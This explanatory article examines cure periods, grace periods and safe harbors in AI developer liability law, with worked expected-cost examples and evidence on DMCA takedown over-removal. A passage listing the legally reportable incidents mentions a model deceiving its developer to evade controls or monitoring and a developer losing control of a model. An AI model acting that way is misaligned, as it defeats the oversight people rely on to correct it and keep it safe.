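# Cure periods and safe harbors in AI developer liability

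## What are cure periods, grace periods, notice-and-takedown rules and safe harbors?

Cure periods, grace periods, notice-and-takedown rules and safe harbors are parts of a law that excuse a company from a penalty or lawsuit if it meets certain conditions. One of the best-known examples is a US rule from the 1990s that lets websites hosting other people's uploads avoid copyright damages by removing an infringing file once the owner complains. Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union now write similar clauses for companies that develop AI, including frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models.

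A legislator drafting such a law has to decide whether, and how far, to excuse a developer that breaks a safety rule or whose model hurts someone. The developer may have fixed the problem quickly, published its safety methods beforehand, or reported itself before anyone else noticed. Excusing developers that take these steps gives companies a reason to take them, but it also reduces the penalty for the violation.

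### The four devices

A cure period is a set time after a company is notified of a violation in which it can fix the problem and avoid the penalty. Under the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, for example, the attorney general must give a company written notice and 60 days to fix a violation, and cannot sue if the company fixes it and documents the fix in that time. The period starts with the notice, no matter how long the violation has already gone on.

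A grace period starts on a fixed date. The law is in effect, but for a set time the authorities do not enforce it or do not impose fines. The EU's AI Act gave one to providers of the most advanced models. They had to comply with their duties from 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's powers to demand information, require changes to a model and impose fines began only on 2 August 2026, as the Commission explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. During that year, the Commission's AI Office collected information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them. Fines can now reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

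Lawyers also use the phrase more loosely. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, applies it to the two extra years the Act gives models already on the market before 2 August 2025. Those models have a later deadline to comply, which differs from having a duty that already applies but that nobody can enforce yet.

Under a notice-and-takedown rule, a platform keeps its protection only if it removes unlawful material once someone reports it. Section 512(c) of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* frees a host from money damages over a user's upload if the host did not know of the infringement and removes the file "expeditiously" on notice. This type of condition is a knowledge trigger, meaning that the company becomes liable only once it learns of the harm, on its own or from someone else, and has no duty to search for it. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers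 Under Section 512(c)* describes the arrangement as a "grand bargain" in which internet companies are shielded from most liability in return for cooperating with copyright owners.

A safe harbor is any rule that protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. Notice-and-takedown is one kind of safe harbor, but many others involve no notice. For example, section 512(a) protects an internet provider that merely carries traffic if, among other conditions, someone else started the transmission and the provider passes the material on unchanged.

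The safe harbors that states have enacted for frontier AI are modest so far. They relieve developers only of state rules that duplicate federal ones, and of the state penalties for breaking those rules. California's SB 53, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), lets a state agency designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is about as strict as California's, or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard, and does, counts as complying with the state's reporting section. If it declares this but falls short of the standard, it violates the state law. New York has a similar clause. In Illinois, a developer that follows a designated federal regime counts as complying with the corresponding requirements of the whole act, not just those on incident reporting. But the regime must also cover the mitigation of catastrophic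 risk and require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, would go much further and offer immunity to developers that publish safety documents.

| Device | What starts it | What it forgives | What the company must do | When protection arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cure period | A notice from the enforcer | Usually the public penalty; damages only if the law says so | Fix the violation within the set time, and often document the fix | After the violation, and possibly after the harm |
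| Grace period | A date | Fines, and sometimes all enforcement, during the period | Usually nothing to earn it, though its duties may already apply | Before any harm, for every company covered |
| Notice-and-takedown | A notice about particular material, or knowledge of it | Damages, in the copyright example | Remove the material quickly | Before the harm, while the company does not know; afterwards only if it removes the material |
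| Safe harbor in general | The company's own conduct | Fines, damages or both, depending on the law | Meet the stated conditions, such as following a standard | Usually before the harm, if the company already meets the conditions |

The timing matters because a cure period lets a company fix a violation after it has happened. This works well for a missing document, which the company can still publish, but much less well for an injury, which nothing the company does in the next 60 days will undo. A safe harbor tied to a standard requires the company to act beforehand, and whether that prevents harm depends on how good the standard is.

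### What the company would owe without them

The value of any of these protections depends on the liability a company would face without it. *Safe Harbors and Chilling Effects*, a course page on copyright, includes an exercise on whether Google needs the section 512 safe harbor in every instance. If a claim would fail anyway, protection from it saves the company little beyond some legal fees, so the company has little reason to meet the conditions.

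An AI developer can face two kinds of claim. A public enforcer, usually a state attorney general, can seek a penalty because the developer broke a statute, whether or not anyone was hurt. An injured person can sue privately to collect damages. In California, only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, which go up to $1 million per violation. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and gives private parties no right to sue over violations of the act. Illinois sets the same maximums and also gives private parties no such right.

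None of this takes away lawsuits that victims could already bring. The California and New York laws state that they do not limit rights or remedies under existing law, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contained the same clause in its engrossed version (the text as amended and passed by one chamber). So someone injured by a model cannot sue its developer for breaking the RAISE Act, but can still sue under ordinary tort law if that law gives them a claim.

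Under that ordinary law, most claims require proof of negligence, meaning that the company took less care than a reasonable company would have and that this carelessness caused the harm. This can be hard to prove when the developer holds the evidence. Under strict liability, the company must pay for the harm it caused no matter how careful it was, a rule American courts have long applied to activities such as blasting with explosives.

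Product liability, the law on defective products, combines strict liability and negligence. American courts typically hold a manufacturer strictly liable for an item that left the factory different from its design. For claims about the design itself or a missing warning, they apply a test closer to negligence, such as whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the injury. In a negligence case, a careful company might have won anyway, and a safe harbor for following a standard settles that argument in advance. Under strict liability, the safe harbor protects a company that would otherwise have had to pay damages even if it had been careful.

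Legislators can also offer less than full protection by changing who has to prove what. An affirmative defense defeats a claim if the defendant proves it. A rebuttable presumption is something the court takes as true until the other side disproves it. The Texas act has both. It presumes that a company used reasonable care unless the attorney general shows otherwise. It also gives an affirmative defense to a defendant that discovers its own violation in certain ways, including through feedback from others or through red-team testing, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its faults.

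Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, describe these as affirmative defenses and include substantial compliance with a risk-management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body. The enacted wording looks narrower, because following the framework (or a recognized equivalent) seems to help only a company that found the violation through its own internal review. On this reading, a company that adopts the framework but does not find the violation this way gets no defense from it.

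### Which companies count as frontier developers

The Texas act covers almost anyone who develops or deploys an AI system in the state, while the frontier laws cover far fewer companies. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) names California, New York and Illinois as states that have enacted oversight laws for frontier AI.

California's law came first, in September 2025. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model) using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

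The other two states now use the same thresholds. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced a computing test for large developers with California's revenue test. It also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to their present level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that also takes effect on 1 January 2027 and adds yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028.

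Connecticut adopted the same thresholds for a narrower purpose. According to Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026), the law protects whistleblowers at all frontier developers and requires the large ones to have internal channels for reporting risks, with both provisions taking effect on 1 October 2026.

The three oversight laws require every frontier developer to publish a basic report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only large developers must also publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk. The main penalty clause in each law applies only to large developers, so a company below the revenue threshold must report incidents but faces no fine under that clause for failing to. None of the three clauses gives a developer time to cure a violation.

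### Two outcomes to judge

Protective clauses might do good by reducing risk or by increasing disclosure, meaning that the authorities or the public learn of failures. A developer reduces risk when it makes serious harm less likely, such as by securing its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft or holding back a model that fails its tests. A developer could do either one without the other, for example by reporting every incident promptly but changing nothing.

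California's legislature addressed incident reporting and developers' due care in separate findings, according to the text in AGORA. It supported incident reports because they let the government monitor and respond to emerging risks. In another finding, it acknowledged that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

The reports that the three laws require also cover less than the word "incident" suggests. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

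- someone gains access to, alters or steals model weights without authorization, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk (broadly, one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident) turns into actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

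California allows 15 days for a report and the other two states allow 72 hours, but all three require one within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm, so many near misses would come to light only if developers chose to report them, and legal protection might influence that choice.

The same clause can improve reporting while weakening prevention, or the reverse. A use limit, for example, bars a report made to an authority from being used as evidence against the company that made it. The developer has less to lose by reporting, so it should report more. But if the victims of an incident then struggle to prove their case, a careless release costs the developer less, so it has less reason to take care. Heavy damages with no protection for reports make prevention worth paying for, but they also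 tempt developers to keep thin records and to decide that a borderline event was not an incident. Self-report credit, a reduced penalty for a company that reports its own violation before anyone catches it, is meant to avoid both problems. It works only if the discount is big enough to bring companies forward and the remaining penalty is still big enough to make the violation worth avoiding.

The two outcomes can also support each other, since one developer's report may let its competitors fix the same flaw. But the number of reports is still a poor measure of safety. If reports double in the year after a state adopts a use limit, developers may have become more candid or their models may have failed more often, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which.

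## How does forgiving a violation change what a company does beforehand?

Companies know about a cure period or a self-report discount in advance, so these clauses can change their behavior long before a regulator sends a notice. Scholars of law and economics analyze this by comparing expected costs. The expected cost of an outcome is its cost to the company multiplied by its probability.

A company decides whether to take a precaution, whether to look for flaws, and whether to tell the authorities what it finds. The dollar figures below are invented for illustration, and the company in the examples cares only about its average costs.

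### Taking care

Suppose a precaution costs $3 million. Without it, the company will certainly violate the law, and the regulator has a 0.2 chance of catching the violation. The penalty is $40 million, and fixing the problem afterwards costs $5 million more. If the law has no cure period, a company that skips the precaution expects to pay 0.2 × (40 + 5) = $9 million. The precaution is cheaper, so the company takes it.

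If the legislature adds a cure period that cancels the whole penalty once the company fixes the problem, skipping the precaution now costs 0.2 × $5 million = $1 million on average. The company will probably never receive a notice, so it does better to wait for one than to take the precaution.

In general, let *c* be the cost of the precaution, *p* the chance of getting caught, *F* the penalty and *K* the cost of the later fix. The company takes the precaution if *c* is less than *p*(*F* + *K*) without a cure period, or less than *pK* with one. The cure period therefore reduces the expected cost of skipping the precaution by *pF*, which is $8 million here.

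Waiting is a problem when the precaution would have prevented more than $3 million of harm. A legislature that wants to keep a cure period and still get the precaution has several options:

| Rule | Expected cost of skipping the $3 million precaution | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| No cure period | 0.2 × 45 = $9 million | Takes the precaution |
| Full cure period | 0.2 × 5 = $1 million | Waits |
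| Full cure period, with the chance of getting caught raised to 0.7 | 0.7 × 5 = $3.5 million | Takes the precaution |
| Cure period for the first violation only | $1 million until the first notice, then $9 million | Waits until the first notice, then takes the precaution |
| A cure cuts the penalty to $12 million | 0.2 × (12 + 5) = $3.4 million | Takes the precaution |
| Full cure period, but victims can collect damages (a 0.1 chance of paying $30 million) | 1 + 3 = $4 million | Takes the precaution |

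Better detection would lead the company to take the precaution only if the chance of getting caught rose from 0.2 to above 0.6. Detection works here only because the late fix costs more than the precaution. If the fix cost $2 million, the company would wait even if it were certain to get caught. Many paperwork violations give companies the same reason to wait, since publishing a document late costs about as much as publishing it on time.

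If the law allows only one cure, the company has reason to take the precaution only after its first notice, which may come late. If the company faces the same choice with every new model, and the regulator has a 0.2 chance of catching it each time, the first notice comes on average with the fifth model. Reducing the penalty instead of waiving it works better here. The precaution stays worthwhile as long as the remaining penalty is above $10 million, so the state could forgive almost three quarters of the penalty and the company would still take the precaution.

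A legislature could also reserve the cure period for companies that took the precaution and violated the law anyway. If the precaution fails one time in ten, a careful company without a cure period expects to pay 0.1 × 9 = $0.9 million in penalties and repairs. Forgiving its penalty leaves $0.1 million in expected repairs, while a careless company still faces the full $9 million. The regulator then has to judge whether a company was careful, which is harder than checking whether it has fixed the problem.

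The $40 million penalty is also far above the state frontier laws' maximum of $1 million for a first violation. With a $1 million penalty, skipping the precaution would cost 0.2 × (1 + 5) = $1.2 million. The company would skip it even without a cure period, so adding one would not change its decision.

### Looking for flaws

A company can't fix or report a flaw it doesn't know about. Suppose a new model has a 30% chance of having a serious flaw, a $1 million test would find any such flaw, and fixing it would cost $5 million.

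Under a knowledge trigger, a company isn't liable for a flaw that nobody has found, even if the flaw injures people. A company that tests expects to spend 1 + 0.3 × 5 = $2.5 million. If it doesn't test, it pays for a fix only if the model has a flaw and an outsider finds it and tells the company. The chance of an outsider doing so is 0.2 for each flaw, so the expected cost is 0.3 × 0.2 × 5 = $0.3 million, and the company is better off not testing.

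A duty to test reverses the company's incentive, giving it a reason to test whatever it expects to find. If failing to test is itself a violation, with the same 0.2 chance of a $40 million penalty, the expected cost is $8.3 million without testing and $2.5 million with it.

A knowledge trigger makes more sense for a website that hosts millions of other people's files than for a company that built the product itself. Without one, the host would have to check everything its users upload, while the developer can test its own model before release.

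A company can satisfy a duty to test with an easy test. The duty does more if the company must record what it found and outsiders can examine the record. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that, without such requirements, developers in safety-critical fields have a "perverse incentive" to suppress documentation of dangers. Companies can have the same incentive after an accident. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI, companies bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and there are signs of this in cyber insurance.

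### Telling the authorities

A company that knows it has committed a violation can report it or hope that nobody notices. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) works out how much to reduce the sanction for those who report themselves. In its basic model, each person would gain some benefit from a harmful act. The authorities check people with probability *p* and impose a sanction *s* on the offenders they find. People commit the act if the benefit is at least *ps*, the expected sanction.

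Now let anyone who reports the act pay a fixed amount *r* instead. Offenders report if *r* is no higher than *ps*. If the authorities set *r* equal to *ps*, the act costs an offender as much on average as it did before, so the same people commit it. But they all report it, and the authorities save the cost of checking them. (They still have to check people who report nothing, or the threat would disappear.)

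In the running example, the expected penalty is 0.2 × $40 million = $8 million. A company that reports itself should therefore pay $8 million, or slightly less so that it prefers to report. This is an 80 percent discount on the official penalty, but it doesn't weaken deterrence, because the company exchanges a one-in-five risk of paying $40 million for a certain payment of $8 million. If the state forgave the entire penalty, companies would have more reason to report but also more reason to break the law, since they could violate the rule, report themselves and pay no penalty.

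The penalty reduction needed to get a company to report a violation depends partly on the cost of fixing it. A company that reports will usually have to fix the problem, while a silent company fixes it only if the regulator catches it. Suppose the fix costs $5 million, the full penalty is $40 million, and the chance of being caught is 20%. Silence then has an expected cost of 0.2 × (40 + 5) = $9 million. Reporting with a penalty reduced to $8 million costs 8 + 5 = $13 million, so the company would keep quiet. The reduced penalty has to fall to $4 million before reporting costs no more than silence.

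With full forgiveness, a company that committed a violation and then reported it would pay only for the $5 million fix. The company would still take its $3 million precaution, but it would drop any precaution that cost between $5 million and $9 million.

The reduction should also depend on when the company reports. Kaplow and Shavell recommend a large reduction for someone who confesses when the police have little evidence and a small one when they already have a lot. If investigators have an 80% chance of proving the case, the expected penalty is $32 million, and a company that comes forward then should pay about that much.

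The model also helps explain why some offenders don't report. The discount may be too small, or they may know that they in particular are unlikely to be caught. Others may not know they have broken the law, for example because they don't realize that a chemical they use is a regulated toxic substance. A bigger discount won't lead those companies to report unless they also have a reason to check for violations.

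Kaplow and Shavell mention that early news of a toxic spill can help limit the damage, a benefit of reporting that their formula doesn't count. If a quick warning about an AI model could prevent further injuries, a legislature might reasonably offer more leniency for reporting than the formula suggests and accept some loss of deterrence.

### When a company's own monitoring works against it

Liability can discourage companies from both looking for violations and reporting them. In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, Arlen and Kraakman (1997) studied companies that are strictly liable for their employees' wrongdoing. One of their examples is a securities firm that could record its brokers' phone calls to catch fraud. Recording deters some brokers, which reduces the firm's liability. But it also produces evidence of the frauds that still happen, which increases the firm's liability.

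Monitoring can increase the fines a firm expects to pay even when it reduces violations. In a simple example, five employees break the law if the firm doesn't monitor them, and the authorities detect each violation with probability 1/5, so the firm expects to pay one fine. If the firm does monitor, only three employees break the law, but the probability of detection rises to 1/2, so it expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. The firm therefore chooses not to monitor, and raising the fine gives it even more reason not to.

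A company has even less incentive to investigate or report a wrong after it has happened, because doing so can no longer prevent the wrong but can still add to the company's liability. Employees who realize this may not believe a threat to investigate them, in which case the threat won't deter them.

Arlen and Kraakman generally favor a high default penalty that falls to a lower, "residual" penalty for companies that monitor, investigate and report. They set the residual penalty at the harm divided by the probability of detection. Suppose each wrong in their example does $10 million of harm. For a company that monitors, the probability of detection is 1/2, so the residual penalty is $10 million ÷ 1/2 = $20 million per detected wrong. With three wrongs remaining, the company expects to pay 3 × 1/2 × $20 million = $30 million, which equals the harm those wrongs do.

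A company that doesn't monitor should face a default penalty of at least $10 million ÷ (1/5) = $50 million. At that minimum, it expects to pay 5 × 1/5 × $50 million = $50 million, again equal to the harm. Monitoring saves the company $20 million in penalties and its victims $20 million in harm, so the company will monitor whenever the reduction in harm is worth the cost.

Getting the company to report may take an even higher default penalty. Suppose it has discovered a violation that the authorities have only a 0.2 chance of finding on their own. Reporting costs the $20 million residual penalty, while staying silent costs an expected $10 million (0.2 × the $50 million default penalty). Silence costs more than reporting only if the default penalty is above $100 million.

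Arlen and Kraakman reject full forgiveness even for companies that do everything asked of them. A company that owes nothing once it has met its monitoring duties has less reason to prevent wrongs in ways the law doesn't list, such as changing how it pays its staff. It also has less reason to cut back on an activity that remains harmful despite the monitoring.

They are also skeptical of use limits, because they doubt companies would trust officials to ignore what they had read. At the time, at least 18 states had gone further and made companies' environmental audit reports privileged, which generally kept the reports out of civil, criminal and administrative cases. The privilege can protect guilty employees as well as the company. It also leaves the authorities to build their case without the company's records, so penalties must be much higher to deter violations as effectively as before.

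The argument needs some adjustment for AI. Arlen and Kraakman mainly have deliberate wrongdoing in mind, although they say its basic structure also suits accidents governed by strict liability. Under negligence, a developer's test records can help it as well as hurt it, because they may prove that it took reasonable care. The fear of creating evidence should therefore be strongest in companies that expect their records to look bad.

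### Harm larger than the company can pay

All these calculations assume that the company can pay what it owes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) examined what happens when it can't. Someone with $30,000 in assets treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because $30,000 is all they can lose. Likewise, a utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and spend too little on its safety.

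A developer that can't pay for all the harm it might cause can have more reason to take care under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets and could cause a $100 billion accident. A $150 million precaution would reduce the chance of the accident from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, preventing $500 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer considers only the $20 billion it could lose, so the precaution saves it 0.5 percent of that, or $100 million, and it doesn't take the precaution. Under negligence, taking the precaution removes its liability altogether, which saves it 1 percent of $20 billion, or $200 million, so it does. Shavell proves more generally that companies begin to take proper care at a lower level of wealth under negligence than under strict liability.

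A safe harbor that required the right precaution would fully protect companies from liability, but only if they took that precaution. This is an advantage where the alternative is strict liability. The safe harbor adds less incentive where courts already apply a clear negligence standard, and none if companies can qualify without taking the precaution.

Insurance could cover damages that a developer cannot pay itself, but companies with too few assets have little reason to buy it, because much of the premium covers losses they would never have paid. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, proposes requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophic risks. The state laws cover catastrophic risks with no upper limit, so liability is weakest for the largest accidents those laws address.

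### Reputation and competition

A company may lose customers over a violation even if the state forgives it. Suppose news of the violation would cost the company $15 million in lost business. Even with a full cure period, skipping the precaution then has an expected cost of 0.2 × (5 + 15) = $4 million, so the company takes the precaution.

The same loss makes reporting much less attractive. Silence now costs 0.2 × (40 + 5 + 15) = $12 million. A public report costs at least $20 million in repairs and lost business even if the state forgives the entire penalty, so forgiveness alone can't make reporting the less expensive choice, but keeping the report confidential could. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends voluntary, anonymized reporting to an incident database, which might avoid some of this cost.

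Reputation also discourages some types of harm more than others. Customers can leave a supplier whose product fails them, but bystanders hurt by a product have no purchases to withhold. Trout therefore expects market forces to do more to prevent small risks and product accidents than catastrophic accidents that hit outsiders. An accident at one developer could also damage the whole industry's reputation, and that developer would bear only part of the cost.

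Competition can make a precaution cost more than the company spends on it. If a $3 million test delays a release and the delay loses $10 million of business to a rival, the test costs $13 million in total. That is more than the $9 million expected cost of neglect, so the company skips the test even without a cure period. Trout describes frontier developers as in an "existential race" for market share that distorts their research spending, and adds that founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. An overconfident founder who puts the chance of getting caught at 0.05 instead of 0.2 would expect neglect to cost only $2.25 million.

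A rule that binds every competitor reduces the disadvantage of being careful. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds in a game-theoretic model that competition strongly affects how much companies invest in safety, and that minimum safety requirements raise that investment. But the model has a single AI provider selling to several competing firms, so it doesn't capture a race among frontier developers.

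### Uncertainty about the law

The discussion so far assumes that the company knows exactly what the law requires. Under negligence law it often doesn't, because a court decides afterwards what counted as reasonable care. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, showed that this uncertainty can make companies too careless or too careful.

In their model a company chooses a level of risk, *x*. The expected harm to others is *L*(*x*), and *F*(*x*) is the probability that a court will find that level of risk unlawful and make the company pay for the harm. *L*′ and *F*′ are the rates at which the two rise as the company takes more risk. At the level of risk that is best for society, the company's own gain from taking a little more is:

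[1 − *F*(*x*)] × *L*′(*x*) − *F*′(*x*) × *L*(*x*)

The first half of the formula is the extra harm that others will bear because the company may escape liability. The second half is the greater chance that the company will have to pay for all the harm, including harm that would have happened even if it had complied. The company takes too much risk if the first half is larger and is too cautious if the second half is larger.

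Suppose a developer has taken every sensible precaution but thinks there is still a 10 percent chance that a court will find it negligent and make it pay $40 million. Another round of testing would cost $2 million and prevent only $0.5 million of expected harm. But it would also look good in court and reduce the chance of losing to 2 percent, which saves the developer an expected $3.2 million (8 percent of $40 million). The developer therefore pays for the testing, even though it costs more than the harm it prevents. In other cases, the developer might delay a useful model or never release it.

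The best theoretical case for a safe harbor is that if the law states in advance that the sensible precautions are enough, a developer no longer has to pay for extra ones just to impress a court. A clear standard also removes some of the temptation to take too few precautions, because a company that falls short of it has less hope of arguing its way out of liability.

Limiting damages can also prevent excessive caution, without a safe harbor. Calfee and Craswell show that companies have no incentive to overcomply if those that break the standard pay only for the harm beyond what a compliant company would have caused. This may be hard to apply to AI, because a court would have to work out how much of an accident's harm would have occurred had the company complied. Limiting damages this way also leaves companies with an incentive to take too much risk, unless damages rise to make up for the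 cases in which they escape liability.

Companies have their own reasons to want clear rules. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) finds that more legal uncertainty makes firms worse off when larger departures from the law are more likely to bring enforcement. But uncertainty that harms firms doesn't necessarily harm the public, and companies may ask for a safe harbor even where uncertainty leads them to take useful precautions.

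The case for a safe harbor also depends on legislators knowing which precautions are sensible. Arlen and Kraakman generally prefer strict liability as a way to encourage prevention because it uses companies' knowledge of their own operations and doesn't require courts to specify the right measures. A fixed standard loses that advantage. If a developer discovers a better precaution a month after the state adopts the standard, the safe harbor gives it no reason to use that precaution until the state updates the standard.

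## What did notice-and-takedown make platforms do?

Congress passed section 512, the copyright safe harbor for online services, as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act in 1998. Most platforms adapted by removing reported material quickly, often even when they doubted the complaint.

### The section 512 procedure

The notice procedure applies to hosts, which store what users upload, and to search engines, which link to it. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, set out how it works:

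1. A copyright owner or its agent sends a notice. It must identify the copyrighted work and say where the infringing copy is, precisely enough for the host to find it. The sender also states a good-faith belief that nobody authorized the use. The penalty of perjury covers only the sender's claim to represent the owner, not the claim that the material infringes.
2. The host removes the material "expeditiously." The act sets no number of hours.
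3. The host tells the user, who can dispute the removal in a counter-notice. The user has to give a name and address, and the host forwards the counter-notice to the person who complained.
4. The complainant must then sue the user or give up. If there is no lawsuit, the host puts the material back 10 to 14 business days after it received the counter-notice.

Search engines have to remove links when they receive a notice, but they don't have to tell the page's owner, so steps 3 and 4 don't apply to them.

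Every protected service must also have a policy of closing the accounts of "repeat infringers" in "appropriate circumstances," though the act defines neither phrase. Anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a notice or counter-notice owes damages to those harmed as a result.

Congress left copyright owners to find infringements because they know what they own. A host can still lose its protection if it ignores obvious signs of a specific infringement.

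### Why removal is the cheaper mistake

A host that receives a doubtful notice risks up to $150,000 in damages for each work if it keeps material that infringes. Removing lawful material usually costs the host nothing, because the user would have to meet a high standard to win a lawsuit over the removal, and many hosts rule out such claims in their terms of service.

Suppose a host thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that a notice is correct and that ignoring it would lead to the maximum award of $150,000. Keeping the file then has an expected cost of 0.01 × $150,000 = $1,500, before legal fees. Few posts are worth that much to a host, so it removes the file even though it is almost sure the file is lawful.

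The people who send notices also risk very little. A federal appeals court held in 2004 that a sender's good faith depends on what the sender actually believed, and that the law doesn't require a full investigation. In 2016 the same court required senders to first consider fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission, for example in criticism or parody. But it again looked only at the sender's own belief. A victim of a false notice can recover only losses it can prove, and hosts told Urban and colleagues that suing was therefore rarely worthwhile.

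That leaves the counter-notice as the user's main protection, but users hardly ever send one. Urban and colleagues interviewed or surveyed 29 online services and a smaller group of copyright owners and enforcement firms. Only one respondent received more than a handful of counter-notices a year, and many received none. Services said that users find the notices threatening and don't want to give their home address to a company that might sue them. Even a successful counter-notice can come too late. In October 2008, YouTube took down several of John McCain's presidential campaign videos after copyright complaints, and the ten-business-day wait for restoration was a large part of the time left before the November election.

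Most of the services said they removed material when they were unsure. Four removed everything they received a notice about. One had a review board for difficult cases and described each decision to reject a notice as "betting the company." Another said its staff made up to six attempts to find the material described in a notice, although 7 to 8 percent of requests were for files that weren't on its servers.

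The repeat-infringer rule makes a doubtful notice more serious for the user. Most services count each notice as a strike and close the account after several, but one suspended users' posting rights at the second notice because it thought this was the only safe reading of "repeat." A notice is only an accusation, so users can lose their accounts under these policies without anyone having established that they infringed.

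Some services resisted takedown requests. In 2014 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, received 21 requests and rejected 76 percent of them. Reddit received 176 and rejected 62 percent. The services that pushed back tended to receive few notices and to have a loyal community of users, whose goodwill they could lose by removing too much. Many of their lawyers also thought it was right to protect users from bad notices.

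An experiment by Fiala and Husovec supports the view that cost drives over-removal. Participants played platforms and creators. Under ordinary notice-and-takedown rules, the platforms removed too much and the creators seldom objected. The researchers then let creators pay a deposit to have an independent reviewer examine a removal, with the platform covering the cost if it had been wrong. Under this rule, platforms made fewer mistakes and creators challenged more decisions. Laboratory participants have less at stake than a real company, but the experiment directly changed what platforms paid for a wrongful removal, which studies of real notices can't do.

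### How much lawful material came down?

Urban and colleagues also examined the notices themselves, using Lumen, a public archive to which Google and a few other companies send the takedown requests they receive. Between May and October 2013, Lumen collected 108.3 million requests, 99.8 percent of them to Google's web search.

The researchers drew a random sample of 1,826 requests. They and a group of law students compared each request with the page it targeted. They checked whether the page contained the work, whether the notice met the legal requirements, whether fair use might apply, and whether the complaint concerned copyright at all. In 26 percent of cases the material had already disappeared, and they assumed the sender was right unless the notice itself suggested otherwise, so the study probably undercounts errors.

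In 4.2 percent of requests, the material clearly didn't match the work. One request on behalf of the singer Usher, for example, targeted a film called *House of Usher*. This rate implies about 4.5 million such requests across the whole archive, with a margin of error from 2 million to 7 million. Another 28.4 percent were of questionable validity for other reasons. Just over 15 percent of all requests didn't clearly identify the work or the material, 7.3 percent targeted material that might be fair use, and 2.3 percent were about something other than copyright, such as trademarks or defamation.

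A court might have upheld many of the claims that the study classed as questionable. The study counted requests, not removals, but Google reported at about that time that it granted 97.5 percent of requests, so it must have granted most of the questionable ones too. The harm to lawful speech was probably smaller than the percentages suggest, because more than two thirds of the requests targeted file-sharing and file-search sites. Google helped to fund the research but, according to the paper, neither directed the work nor saw the results before publication.

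Requests to Google's image search were much worse. In a separate sample of 1,732, the researchers found that 70.2 percent raised serious questions. One person had sent more than half of the sample, and none of that person's complaints were about copyright. Excluding that person's requests, the figure was 36.8 percent. The image search requests came mainly from individuals and small businesses, and they targeted blogs, personal websites and social media posts, where a mistaken removal is more likely to silence someone.

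Other researchers avoided the problem of judging real complaints by sending false ones. In 2004 the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom opened accounts with ten internet providers and posted a famous 19th-century political essay, long out of copyright. It then complained to each provider under a different identity, and seven of the ten removed the essay. Researchers at Oxford ran a similar test with a passage from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. A British provider took it down without question, while an American one first asked for the formal statements that section 512 requires. Both tests are old and very small, but the material was clearly lawful.

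Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren (2018) later found far fewer errors among genuine copyright complaints. They examined requests to Google about 9,890 web addresses on Israel's national domain. Two thirds had nothing to do with copyright, and most of those came from a single sender trying to remove material that damaged someone's reputation. Of the genuine copyright requests, at least 88 percent concerned clear infringements and about 5 percent concerned material that was probably lawful. Notices sent in bad faith may therefore account for much of the problem.

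Parodies are harder to judge. Erickson and Kretschmer followed 1,839 music-video parodies uploaded in 2012 and found that 40.8 percent were gone four years later. They attribute about a third of the removals to copyright notices, and they think many of the videos should have qualified for an exception to copyright.

The Stanford list includes a warning that academics and advocates with an interest in free expression carried out many of these studies. There is much less evidence on the opposite failure, where a platform leaves unlawful material up after being told about it. It seems safe to conclude that platforms remove a substantial amount of lawful material under section 512, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much.

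### Germany's hate-speech law

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) applied a similar approach to hate speech and other criminal content. From January 2018, it required large social networks to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours and other illegal posts within seven days. Fines could reach €50 million, and critics expected platforms to delete anything that looked risky.

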